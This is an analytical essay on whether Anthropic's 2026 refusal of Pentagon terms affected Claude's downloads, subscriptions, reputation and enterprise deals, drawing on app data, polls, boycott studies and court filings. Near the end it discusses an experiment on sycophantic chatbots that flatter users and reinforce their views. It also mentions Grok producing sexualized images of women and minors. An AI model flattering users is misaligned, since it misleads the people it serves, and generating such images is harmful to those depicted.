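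An analyst could instead compare Claude with a weighted average of other apps, choosing the weights to match Claude's growth before the dispute. This works only if at least one of those apps was growing as fast as Claude, because a weighted average can't grow faster than its fastest member. Similarweb found that Claude outgrew ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Perplexity over the year to August. If Claude was also outgrowing them before the dispute, as its rise in January and February suggests, no weighted average of those five would match its growth.

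Comparing countries looks more promising because the refusal concerned the US government, and the surveillance limit protected only Americans. Nelson estimates that US customers spent $104 million in the Claude app between January and May, while customers in South Korea, Japan, Germany and the UK spent around $11 million to $14 million per country. This works out to about 30 cents per American and between 21 and 27 cents per South Korean. Claude evidently earned almost as much per person in a country where people were presumably less concerned about the Pentagon's surveillance powers.

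Still, these figures are levels of spending over five months, and an analyst would need to know how spending changed around 27 February. News of the dispute also reached other countries. Claude led the iPhone chart in Germany within days, so Germany can't show what would have happened without the dispute. And because the Super Bowl audience is mostly American, a monthly comparison between countries couldn't separate the effect of the campaign from that of the refusal.

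Daily figures are the best evidence that the dispute had some effect. Claude's downloads jumped on the days when the refusal, Trump's order and OpenAI's deal were in the news, and none of the other explanations fits the timing as well. But daily figures don't show whether people were acting out of admiration for Anthropic, anger at OpenAI or curiosity, and they reveal little about the effect a month later.

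### Downloads and visits after March

Claude's downloads stayed high after news coverage of the dispute faded. Nelson estimates that worldwide downloads peaked at about 20 million in April and fell to 18 million in May. Similarweb's estimate for August was 17.7 million, nearly ten times the 1.8 million of a year earlier. The April peak is evidence against the dispute being the main cause, since people reacting to the news would mostly have downloaded the app in the first half of March.

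Visits to the website rose until May and then stayed between 947 million and 969 million a month through August. Part of that plateau may be an artifact. Similarweb's web figures leave out the mobile apps and the desktop version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so someone who moved from the website to either would look like a loss. The apps had 157 million monthly users in August, up from 9.1 million a year before. The website had 111 million unique visitors, of whom 74% were returning. (Adding the two totals together would count many people twice.)

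Growth resumed in the autumn. Claude had 1.253 billion visits in October, 23.8% more than in September, according to IT之家's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026), which relays a Forbes article based on Similarweb's data. The headline's claim that Claude surpassed ChatGPT and Gemini refers only to growth rate, and Claude's total was about a fifth of ChatGPT's 6 billion. Similarweb's data, reported in Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026), also showed visits to Anthropic's developer console rising 37% in October, a sign that people were building things with Claude eight months after the refusal.

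Paid online adverts supplied only 0.46% of this traffic. Most visitors typed the address or searched for Claude by name. That fits word of mouth and news coverage, but people who saw the Super Bowl campaign would also have arrived this way.

### Whether the people who joined in protest stayed

Similarweb estimates that six-month retention on claude.ai, the share of new users still active after six months, rose from 25% to 45%. The estimate covers new users in general, so it does not show whether those who came because of the Pentagon dispute stayed.

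The dates make that doubtful. Similarweb's data end in August 2026, so anyone with six months of history must have joined by February. March's new users could be in the figure only if Similarweb counts the month of arrival as the first of the six. Even among February's new users, most would have joined before the refusal. If each of the last three days of February brought twice as many new users as each of the other 25, those three days would account for 6 of every 31 new users that month, or 19%.

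The 45% also describes website users, most of whom presumably don't pay. Subscribers probably stay longer, but suppose they left at the same rate. Keeping 45% after six months means losing about 12.5% of the remaining users each month, so the average new subscriber would pay for 6.4 months of the first year. Anthropic would then need about 780,000 new subscribers to replace the Pentagon agreement, rather than 417,000. Even 780,000 might be too low, because losses usually come early and then slow down.

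ChatGPT still keeps a larger share of its new users than Claude does, though the gap is closing, according to Sensor Tower data reported by The Next Web. None of these estimates separates out the people who joined Claude while the refusal was in the news. Anthropic could do this by comparing retention among everyone who joined between 27 February and mid-March with retention among those who joined in early February, before the refusal, and in April, after the news had died down. It hasn't published such a comparison.

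### Subscriptions and spending

Indagari's later card data, through mid-May, shows Claude's paying customers and consumer revenue up roughly 75% since January. The Next Web reports that the gains continued after the March spike. This is the best evidence that the increase in subscribers didn't simply reverse.

A 75% rise from January to May is hard to reconcile with the claim that subscriptions had already "more than doubled" by March. If they had doubled by then, Claude would have lost an eighth of its subscribers by May. More likely, the two numbers measure different things. Anthropic's spokesperson used the same words about the company's own count of subscribers, while the 75% comes from a sample of US cards. EMARKETER attributes the doubling to Indagari, possibly by mistake.

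Revenue from Claude's mobile app grew much faster, from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July, according to estimates that the analytics firm AppMagic gave the financial news site Benzinga. 鞭牛士's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026) repeats these estimates, but its headline calls the increase of nearly 1,200% year-on-year when it covers only six months. AppMagic's figures exclude subscriptions bought on the web, so some of the increase could come from customers who switched from paying on the web to paying in the app.

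ChatGPT's mobile revenue in July was $312.2 million, up 28% since January. People spent 3 cents in the Claude app for every dollar they spent in ChatGPT's in January, and 31 cents in July. But Claude had only 16.6 million downloads in July, compared with ChatGPT's 77.8 million. Claude's downloads fell 3.5% from June, while its revenue rose 8.8%. Nelson saw the same pattern in May, when Appfigures estimated record Claude revenue of $92 million despite fewer downloads.

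Anthropic was therefore earning more from the users it already had. Some of them could be people who arrived in March and later upgraded, in which case the dispute deserves part of the credit. But they presumably upgraded because they found Claude useful. The online education company DataCamp told TechCrunch that "Claude" had become the most common search on its site, and people who bought Claude only to make a point would be unlikely to look for a course in it.

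### How ChatGPT grew while its share fell

ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May, three months after the boycott, and became the world's highest-earning app for the first time in the third quarter. Claude ranked eighth, up two places, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by 吳 (2026) in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Any loss of users after the Pentagon deal was too small or too brief to stop ChatGPT from growing.

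ChatGPT's share of the market did fall, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the measure. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT fell below 50% of chatbot users for the first time in March. ZDNet Korea puts the figure at about 46%. Similarweb put ChatGPT's share of website visits at 56.7%, down from 77.4% a year earlier, according to The Decoder. But the research firm Graphite estimated ChatGPT's share of web and app sessions across six chatbots at more than 81% in September, according to *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026).

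| What the share measures | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users on web and app, spring 2026 | 46% | 28% | 9% |
| Website visits, 2026 | 56.7% | 25.5% | – |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | – | – |

These estimates can all be right. A person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Claude once a week counts as one user of each, but nearly all of that person's sessions are on ChatGPT. People who add Claude as a second app therefore reduce ChatGPT's share of users substantially while barely changing its share of sessions.

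ChatGPT's share also began falling long before the dispute, and Gemini gained more from the fall than Claude did. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of daily US users dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, a month before anyone had reason to boycott it over the Pentagon. Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.1% over the same period, as 9to5Mac noted in March.

Claude's gains were still considerable in the US, where Sensor Tower estimates that its share rose from 5% in December 2025 to about 14% in May. ZDNet Korea's account of the report links much of this growth to people who needed help with programming or detailed research. But Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Emarketer expected only 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026, against 36.6%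 for ChatGPT. Elliott's assessment fairly describes Claude's reach but doesn't account for how much its users were spending.

Monthly totals can also make ChatGPT's recovery look bigger than it was. Its website had about 5.4 billion visits in February and 6 billion in October, the most in a year. The February low was mostly due to the shorter month, since the site averaged about 193 million visits a day in February and 194 million in October.

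### Why lasting growth doesn't identify the cause

Claude's growth after March doesn't show whether the people who joined because of the Pentagon dispute stayed, since other new users could have replaced them. As an invented example, suppose the dispute brought in a million users in March and 80% of them had left by September. If better products added 300,000 lasting users in each of the six months from April, the two groups would total two million in September, twice as many as in March, but only 200,000 of those users would have come because of the dispute. Total users, visits and revenue would look much the same if everyone who came because of the dispute had stayed and the better products had attracted fewer people.

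Even a protester who stayed may not be a lasting gain. Someone who switched in March might otherwise have switched in June, after a colleague recommended Claude or a better model came out. In that case, the refusal earned Anthropic three extra months of a $20 subscription, or $60. If many people joined earlier than they would have, growth should slow afterwards. Visits did level off in May, but that might also be because most people interested in Claude had already tried it, or because users had moved to the apps.

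Whether the stance made up for the lost contract is easier to judge, because the contract was so small. Customers who each spent less than $100,000 a year provided 26% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. These roughly 40 million customers include developers and small businesses as well as ordinary subscribers. Their share comes to about $9.2 billion, and the Pentagon agreement's maximum of $100 million a year is 1.1% of that. The refusal could therefore have replaced the contract's revenue by increasing revenue from these customers by an amount far too small for any of these methods to detect.

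## What polls, past boycotts and other AI controversies show

In February and March 2026, several pollsters surveyed Americans about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In most of their results, more people sided with Anthropic. None of the pollsters reported asking whether the dispute had led anyone to change chatbots, and usage data can't show why someone opened a Claude account.

### Who had heard of the dispute, and whose side they took

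The earliest results are in Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The interviews took place on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and the day before Amodei published his refusal. Only 12% of adults had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Awareness presumably grew after Trump's order on 27 February.

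The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,563 adult citizens from 6 to 9 March. Given two statements to choose from, 25% chose the one saying the military "should be able to use AI tools any way it wants", 44% chose the one saying AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 32% weren't sure. Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). It described Anthropic's rules and Hegseth's objection to them, then asked voters which side they were on.

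| Poll | For the company | For the military | Democrats for the company | Republicans for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 Feb | 53% | 29% | 58% | 43% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March | 44% | 25% | 64% | 24% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 47% | 31% | 78% | 14% |

The party figures in the second row come from YouGov (2026). Together with the other two rows, they suggest that opinion divided along party lines within about two weeks. On 25 February, Republicans who knew of the dispute were split over penalizing Anthropic, with 44% calling it necessary for national security and 39% calling it government overreach. By 8–12 March, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic. Question wording could explain some of this shift, because Change Research named Hegseth and asked people to take a side. But Trump had also denounced Anthropic in the meantime,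 which gave his supporters a reason to side against it.

By contrast, a March survey of 1,000 Americans by the public relations agency Team Lewis found that 48% approved of labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, while 24% disapproved (Robbins, 2026). Yet 61% of the same sample thought private AI companies should have at least a limited say in decisions about military AI. Many people may have taken "supply chain risk" for an ordinary precaution. In February, Morning Consult had found that 30% of adults were unsure about such designations.

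Wording matters just as much on surveillance. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 76% of Americans were concerned that AI could enable "unprecedented government surveillance". The poll was for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for limits on AI. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone and asked about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", which 45% supported and 44% opposed (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University, 2026). Demand Progress, another campaign group, published a poll in which 53% of voters said that the government shouldn't be able to force AI companies to give the military unrestricted access. That matches Morning Consult's 53%, so the campaigners' result on this narrower question doesn't look inflated.

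### How little Anthropic's reputation changed

The dispute did little for Anthropic's standing with the public as a whole, mainly because most people still had no view of the company. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which uses Morning Consult's daily brand tracking, found that in March and April 73% of US adults either didn't know or had no opinion about whether to trust Anthropic. Another 17% trusted it and 9% didn't, compared with 32% and 23% for OpenAI. Among people with an opinion, a somewhat larger share trusted Anthropic than OpenAI, but far fewer people had an opinion of Anthropic.

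Anthropic's net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who don't) rose by 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026, while OpenAI's fell by 2.2 points. Gemini's rose by 6 points, though Google had not refused the Pentagon anything. If Anthropic's refusal had greatly improved its reputation among ordinary Americans, its net trust should have risen by more than 1.4 points.

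Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) recorded spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. The poll found that most had little to say about particular AI companies because they couldn't tell them apart. But several praised Anthropic unprompted, and a 79-year-old woman in Kansas said she would "certainly be more interested in using Claude because of their ethics". Her answer is about the closest any of these polls comes to evidence of switching, though she expressed only an interest.

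Anthropic did much better in a Harris Poll ranking that Axios (2026) reported in May. It ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible companies in America, while OpenAI ranked 68th. According to Axios' account of the method, the ratings were collected from 13 February to 3 March, so 13 of the 19 days came before Amodei published his statement. People also rated only companies they said they knew. The ranking therefore suggests that, even before the refusal, Anthropic had a good name among the minority who had heard of it. Democrats' and Republicans' scores for Anthropic were only a point apart, which makes the party split in the March polls more striking.

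Online opinion changed more, mostly because OpenAI's standing fell. Digiday's *In graphic detail* gives the analytics firm Pulsar's scores for how positively people discussed each company between 20 February and 4 March. After the refusal and OpenAI's deal, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. Digiday also noted that in the same week Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee their safety. The public was evidently responding to the visible dispute rather than to the dropped pledge.

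### Why approval seldom becomes a purchase

Stated views are a poor guide to what people buy because people can express a view without giving anything up. Pollsters also ask about a single issue, which respondents may not have thought about before. When those respondents next need help with a spreadsheet, their choice also depends on price, habit, quality and which app is already on their phone. People may also give the answer that makes them look principled, though this is less of a problem online than with a live interviewer.

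Many of the people who approve aren't customers. Only 22% of adults told YouGov that they used AI regularly. People who expected AI to harm society favored company limits by 52% to 18%, but those who expected it to do good were divided, with 40% favoring limits and 45% siding with the military. The second group is presumably more likely to buy a chatbot subscription. Liberals were more likely to support limits, but 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones.

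Far more Americans appear to support company limits on military use than use Claude. If 44% of American adults support such limits, that is about 116 million people. In a mid-March poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos, 4.4% of adults said they had used Claude in the past week. Even if all of those users supported the limits and had come because of the dispute, they would make up only about a tenth of supporters.

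Anthropic's stance could still have paid for itself even if almost all of the 116 million people who approved of it did nothing about it. Replacing the Pentagon agreement would take 417,000 subscribers for a year, or about one in 280 of those people.

Distrust predicts behavior just as poorly, because people evidently don't need to trust a chatbot, or the company behind it, to keep using it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31% of adults in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while average trust in ten leading AI brands had been falling since October.

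### Goya's three good weeks

The best-measured comparison is the 2020 boycott of Goya Foods, which sells canned beans and is particularly popular with Latino Americans. In July of that year, its chief executive praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters called for a "buycott", in which people would deliberately buy Goya products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) used purchase data to measure how shoppers responded, and compared counties by how heavily they leaned toward either party.

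Boycott messages dominated social media and news coverage, but the buycott had the larger effect on Goya's sales, which rose 22% overall and 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Even if the full 22% had lasted all three weeks, it would have added only about 1.3% to a year's sales (0.22 × 3 ÷ 52).

Goya's first-time customers came from heavily Republican areas and didn't continue buying the brand, as one of the researchers explains in a release that SciTechDaily reprinted. In heavily Democratic counties, the boycott had a modest effect that lasted for up to eight weeks. But Goya's Latino customers, who tend to vote Democratic and matter most to the company, didn't significantly reduce their purchases. They may have still wanted the products even if they disliked what the chief executive said.

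The Goya affair suggests two lessons for the Claude dispute. First, posts and headlines can be a poor guide to what buyers do, since anyone who relied on them would have predicted that Goya's sales would fall. QuitGPT's totals are open to the same objection because they mixed cancellations with shared posts. Second, a surge from people with no earlier interest in a product can disappear quickly. But Goya is only one grocery brand, and according to Imperial College London, the researchers want to know whether the result holds for other brands and situations.

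Bud Light's sales, by contrast, dropped sharply after conservatives called for a boycott. They were objecting to a personalized can that the brand had sent in April 2023 to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Within about two months, Modelo Especial had overtaken Bud Light as America's best-selling beer, and it was still ahead a year later.

The most likely explanation for the contrast is that many of the people boycotting Bud Light had been drinking it, so they could stop buying it. Goya's loudest critics were probably not its best customers, and its core customers didn't join them. Bud Light drinkers could also buy a nearly identical light beer from the same shelf at about the same price. And because people often drink beer together, a customer whose friends had joined the boycott would have been embarrassed to order a Bud Light. Two cases are too few to establish which of these differences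 mattered most, but they suggest what to look for in the chatbot market.

### Which of these conditions chatbots meet

Chatbots have close substitutes, at least for ordinary tasks, so a ChatGPT user who disapproved of the Pentagon deal could switch to another. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey of late 2025, 82% of users had two or more assistants and 53% had three or more. Those figures are too high for the general public because the sample came mostly from technology forums on Reddit. The estimate from app data, that about one in five chatbot users has more than one app installed, is probably more accurate.

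When switching products is easy, a protest is easy to start and to abandon, but subscriptions tend to prolong it. A shopper who bought Goya beans to make a point had to choose them again on a later trip, and might not have needed more for weeks. A Claude subscriber keeps paying until they cancel. Even a one-month subscription lasts longer than Goya's entire sales boost did, and some subscribers will forget to cancel or find that they like the product. Free users are more like Goya's first-time buyers because they choose again at every visit.

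ChatGPT differs most from Bud Light in how much its customers agree with one another. It has hundreds of millions of users worldwide, and there is no sign that most of them shared a view of an American defense contract. In the Change Research poll, Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, which is the kind of consensus a boycott needs, but most Republicans backed Hegseth. A protest confined to one party in one country can drive away only some of those users. This fits what happened to ChatGPT, which lost some users over a weekend and kept growing.

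Claude's position was more favorable. It began with a small share of users, so a modest number of sympathetic newcomers could make a large difference, whatever everyone else thought. Neither the Goya study nor Claude's published retention figures can show how many of them stayed. Product quality also matters more for an assistant that people use every day than for Goya's canned beans.

### Grok's sexualized images and Character.AI's ban on minors

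If people reward AI developers for being careful, they should also punish carelessness. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make sexualized images of women and minors. xAI restricted the image feature after an international outcry.

Slingshot Strategies found that the Grok images disgusted people across the usual dividing lines, and that responses were more viscerally negative than to any other topic in its interviews. But people's opinion of Grok in general depended more on how they already felt about Musk than on the product. Between April 2025 and April 2026, xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points, the most of the ten AI brands that Laughlin compares. Perplexity, which had no comparable scandal, fell by 5.4 points, so the images may explain little of xAI's loss.

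Grok still had many users about two months after the scandal, despite widespread disgust. The *Epoch AI / Ipsos National AI Usage Survey* (2026) found that in the first week of March, 5% of American adults had used Grok in the past week, compared with 3% for Claude, which was then at the top of Apple's chart after a week of admiring headlines. Grok may have had even more users before the scandal, so the survey doesn't rule out a loss.

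There is some evidence that Grok lost wealthier users. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* reports that the share of Americans earning over $100,000 who actively used Grok fell from about 17% to 11%, while Claude's share rose by 9 points to 17%. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were also used less in this group, but Grok lost more than a third of its users there and ChatGPT less than a tenth. The figures are consistent with users punishing xAI, but equally consistent with well-paid professionals moving to the assistants that were best at office work and programming, which is a simpler explanation for Claude's gain.

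Some of Grok's users had also chosen it because it had fewer rules. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey, taken before the scandal, content policy distinguished Grok's appeal from that of its rivals. Overzealous filtering and made-up information were the two most common complaints across all the platforms. Users who want fewer rules are unlikely to leave because a developer is too permissive, but may well leave if it becomes stricter. The survey reached only 35 Grok users, but the complaint about filtering was widespread, and any developer that markets itself on caution has to contend with it.

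Character.AI is a contrasting case because it restricted its own customers. The company lets people chat with invented characters. In November 2025, after parents had sued it over harm to their children, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The ban removed something those users came for, so it must have reduced use of the service, however much adults approved.

The ban did not obviously improve Character.AI's reputation. The company's net trust fell by 2.5 points in the year to April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, since 64% of adults had no opinion of the company and the lawsuits were in the news during the same year. Without the ban, trust might have fallen further. Epoch AI and Ipsos found that 1% of adults had used Character.AI in the past week, but surveys of adults can't show how many teenagers left after the ban.

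Both cases suggest that the response depends on who bears the harm. Most of the women in Grok's images were not the customers who requested them, so those customers could keep using Grok without being any worse off. At Character.AI, the restriction affected the customers themselves. There is no clear evidence in either case that users moved to a service because it was safer.

### Experiments on safer or more ethical AI

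People say they want safety when pollsters ask them directly. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* found that 44% said safety guardrails would increase their trust, compared with 41% for more user control and 40% for better accuracy. Guardrails hardly stand out from the other two, and the question didn't ask what people would give up to get them.

Researchers try to get better answers with discrete choice experiments, which make people trade one thing for another. Participants choose repeatedly between two products with different traits, and researchers infer from their choices how much each trait matters to them. If price is one of the traits, researchers can also estimate what people would pay for the others. Suppose a safety guarantee adds *a* to a product's appeal and each extra dollar in the monthly price subtracts *b*. A buyer would then pay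 up to *a*/*b* dollars a month for the guarantee. With invented values of 0.6 and 0.1, that would be $6 a month.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used the choice method with 634 people in the US, Germany and Australia and 205 in China. Participants imagined needing AI for a medical, financial or educational decision and chose between two systems. Because nobody had to give up a better assistant or spend their own money, this kind of experiment can rank ethical traits more reliably than it can predict sales.

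Many people worry that developers will make their models more sycophantic because users like it. A sycophantic assistant flatters users and supports what they already think. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants decisions to make, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Some discussed each decision with an ordinary chatbot and others with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic. Participants then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and their answers could determine whether they got it.

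People rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful (*p* < 0.01) and less enjoyable (*p* < 0.05) than the ordinary one. They were also less willing to use it again, although this result was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.10). So a developer may not lose customers by declining to make its model more flattering. The ordinary chatbot also favored people's initial view, offering 63% more arguments for it than against it, so the finding doesn't show that people dislike sycophancy altogether. The tasks were also brief, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for company.

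Flattery mainly harms the user who receives it, so users have a selfish reason to prefer an assistant that flatters less. The result therefore supports the idea that consumers will choose an assistant that is better for them, but it offers little evidence about whether they will pay to protect someone else.

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) describe another experiment that tested whether consumers punish false claims. They told 401 Americans about a fictitious health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to, then revealed what it actually did. When the insurer had falsely denied using AI, participants felt betrayed and judged it more harshly than one that had honestly said it didn't. When it had falsely claimed to use AI, their opinion of it and their willingness to renew the policy were no different than for an insurer that had told the truth.

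If people treat claims about safety in the same way, a developer that exaggerates its caution risks little backlash from consumers who find out, and one that conceals a dangerous practice risks more. The comparison is loose, though, because learning that a health insurer doesn't use AI after all may come as a relief, which could have offset any annoyance at the lie. Someone who subscribed to Claude because of Anthropic's principles would feel no such relief on learning that the company had abandoned those principles.

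## Business customers

Companies that pay for Claude had a different reason from consumers to react to the dispute. Few of them wanted to use it for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's two limits neither hindered nor particularly helped them. They worried that if they kept using Claude, the government's response might make them lose their own government contracts or leave them dependent on a badly weakened supplier.

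### How the dispute reached companies outside the Pentagon

Defense contractors were affected first. They had to keep Claude out of the Pentagon systems covered by the designation, so they had to find out where it was already in use. A supplier might have built Claude into its product, or an engineer might have used it to write some code. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), trade associations said they didn't know whether the Pentagon would reject products that already contained code written by Claude, and small developers had the same worry about open-source libraries. Microsoft, which had integrated Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon, argued that contractors faced urgent compliance costs, S&P Global reported. Some contractors may have found it simpler to drop Claude everywhere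 than to prove which teams had used it and for what.

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the designation. Taken literally, his ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have required Nvidia, which does business with the military, to stop selling chips to Anthropic, as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Anthropic told customers that he had no authority to impose such a ban. On 5 March, Amodei repeated in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and could not tell the judge why Hegseth had made it.

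By then companies had had more than three weeks to act on the announcement, and some had good reason to act even if their lawyers thought it was void. Let *G* be the value of a company's government work, *p* the chance that using Claude will cost it that work, and *B* how much more Claude is worth to the company than the next-best model. Dropping Claude is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* × *G* > *B*.

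Suppose a company's government work is worth $500 million a year and Claude's advantage over rival models is worth $2 million a year (both numbers are invented). The company should then drop Claude if keeping it creates more than a 0.4% chance of losing the government work. The closer rival models are to Claude in quality, the smaller the risk that would justify dropping it.

Major law firms encouraged this kind of caution by telling clients with government contracts to "prepare to deploy alternatives" to Anthropic. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which had no role in the dispute.

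Buyers without government work could instead ask for a right to cancel, which would let them keep using Claude while they wait to see what happens. This costs the buyer little, but Anthropic can no longer count on the revenue.

### What Anthropic's executives swore to

Anthropic supported its 9 March lawsuit with declarations from six of its leaders. Most of the detail about private customers came from Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, and Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer. The table below combines figures from the court's order and WIRED's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* (2026).

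| What the executives described | Value | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three deals on the verge of closing | over $180 million | Fell apart |
| Deals with two leading financial firms | $80 million together | Unsigned, because the firms wanted a right to cancel for any reason |
| Deal with a financial services customer | $15 million | Customer paused negotiations |
| Revenue expected in 2026 from work tied to the Pentagon | hundreds of millions | Forecast, "at risk" in WIRED's account |
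| Possible loss of revenue in 2026 from all customers | hundreds of millions to multiple billions | Forecast |

The first three rows describe events that had already happened, but only the first describes deals that Anthropic had lost. The three deals worth over $180 million can't be the same three as those in the next two rows, which total $95 million, but the two groups may overlap. If they don't, the total is a little over $275 million. Neither account says how long the contracts were. If the $180 million was for three years of service, for example, Anthropic lost $60 million a year.

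Other reported effects are harder to estimate in dollars. Three customers with government contracts ended their agreements with Anthropic, either by their own choice or on the government's instructions. A grocery chain cancelled a sales meeting, citing the designation. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion, but that doesn't mean they cancelled.

Anthropic's executives also had an incentive to choose their worst examples, because a company seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm. The published accounts don't name the customers, which makes the examples hard to check. Some customers who reduced or shortened their contracts mentioned the government's actions, which implies that others didn't, and a few may have been leaving anyway. A buyer could also have used Anthropic's trouble to bargain for better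 terms. Rao's claim that the Pentagon had contacted startups about their use of Claude came second-hand from an investor.

Still, these were sworn statements, and Judge Rita Lin accepted them as "concrete, non-speculative evidence" of harm. They are also compatible with Amodei's assurance, four days before the lawsuit, that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He was describing what the law required of customers, while Smith was describing what they were afraid of. (It's fair to add that Anthropic wanted its customers to be calm and the judge to be alarmed.)

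The forecasts deserve less weight than the reported losses. Rao's range is wide because it depended on how broadly customers interpreted the government's actions. The higher figures assumed that the government would press many companies to leave Anthropic, including companies without military ties. On 26 March, two days after the government's lawyer disowned the broadest threat, Lin granted an injunction that barred agencies from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's orders. This removed much of the basis for the higher figures. Anthropic's later growth doesn't show that Rao exaggerated, because most of what he warned about didn't happen.

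But the injunction didn't end the litigation, and nervous companies could still decline to sign contracts. On the day Lin ruled, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted insiders who thought a lasting designation would cost Anthropic "tens of billions of dollars" in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. It is too early to check that forecast.

### Why growth can hide lost deals

Anthropic's revenue grew extremely fast after the designation. Its run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February and $47 billion by late May, a figure that Quartz (2026) reported when the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. This works out to growth of about 36% a month before 12 February and 41% a month afterwards. (Revenue was therefore doubling about every two months, rather than every six weeks as MediaPost reported.)

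A fast-growing company looks larger by its run-rate revenue than by its recorded revenue. Rao told the court in March that Anthropic's sales since 2023 exceeded $5 billion in total, less than half of the $14 billion run rate it had announced a month earlier. Both figures can be right, because a run rate that high requires only one month with sales of about $1.2 billion.

Anthropic's actual revenue confirms the growth. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, up 1,300% on a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly revenue more than doubled in the three months after the injunction.

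The reported losses may still have been real. The $275 million in troubled deals, even if all of it was annual revenue, equals only 0.8% of the $33 billion that Anthropic added to its run rate between February and May. The dispute could even have cost Anthropic $2 billion a year without outsiders being able to tell from the totals. Without that loss, the run rate in late May would have been $49 billion, which would have required revenue to grow by 43% a month instead of 41%.

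Existing customers were also spending more. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%. At that rate, $14 billion of annual revenue would become $19.6 billion within a year without any new customers, even after subtracting the spending of those who left. Anthropic could therefore lose new deals because of the designation while its total revenue rose. PitchBook made this estimate before Anthropic published detailed accounts, and higher spending by existing customers explains only part of the company's growth.

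The whole market was growing too. Companies spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in making the market look large. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a developer could have lost some market share and still doubled its sales.

Anthropic may also have been short of computing power, since Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Claude's users had frequent outages in the spring. If so, a customer who left freed up capacity for another, and Anthropic lost less than that customer's full revenue.

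The revenue figures do rule out a mass departure. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by usage, and many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If most of them had stopped using Claude in March, revenue would have collapsed in the second quarter. Many customers therefore already had something close to the right to cancel that the financial firms demanded. But Anthropic was offering large customers discounts for multi-year deals that they couldn't cancel. In June, it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than it would earn in the following quarter.

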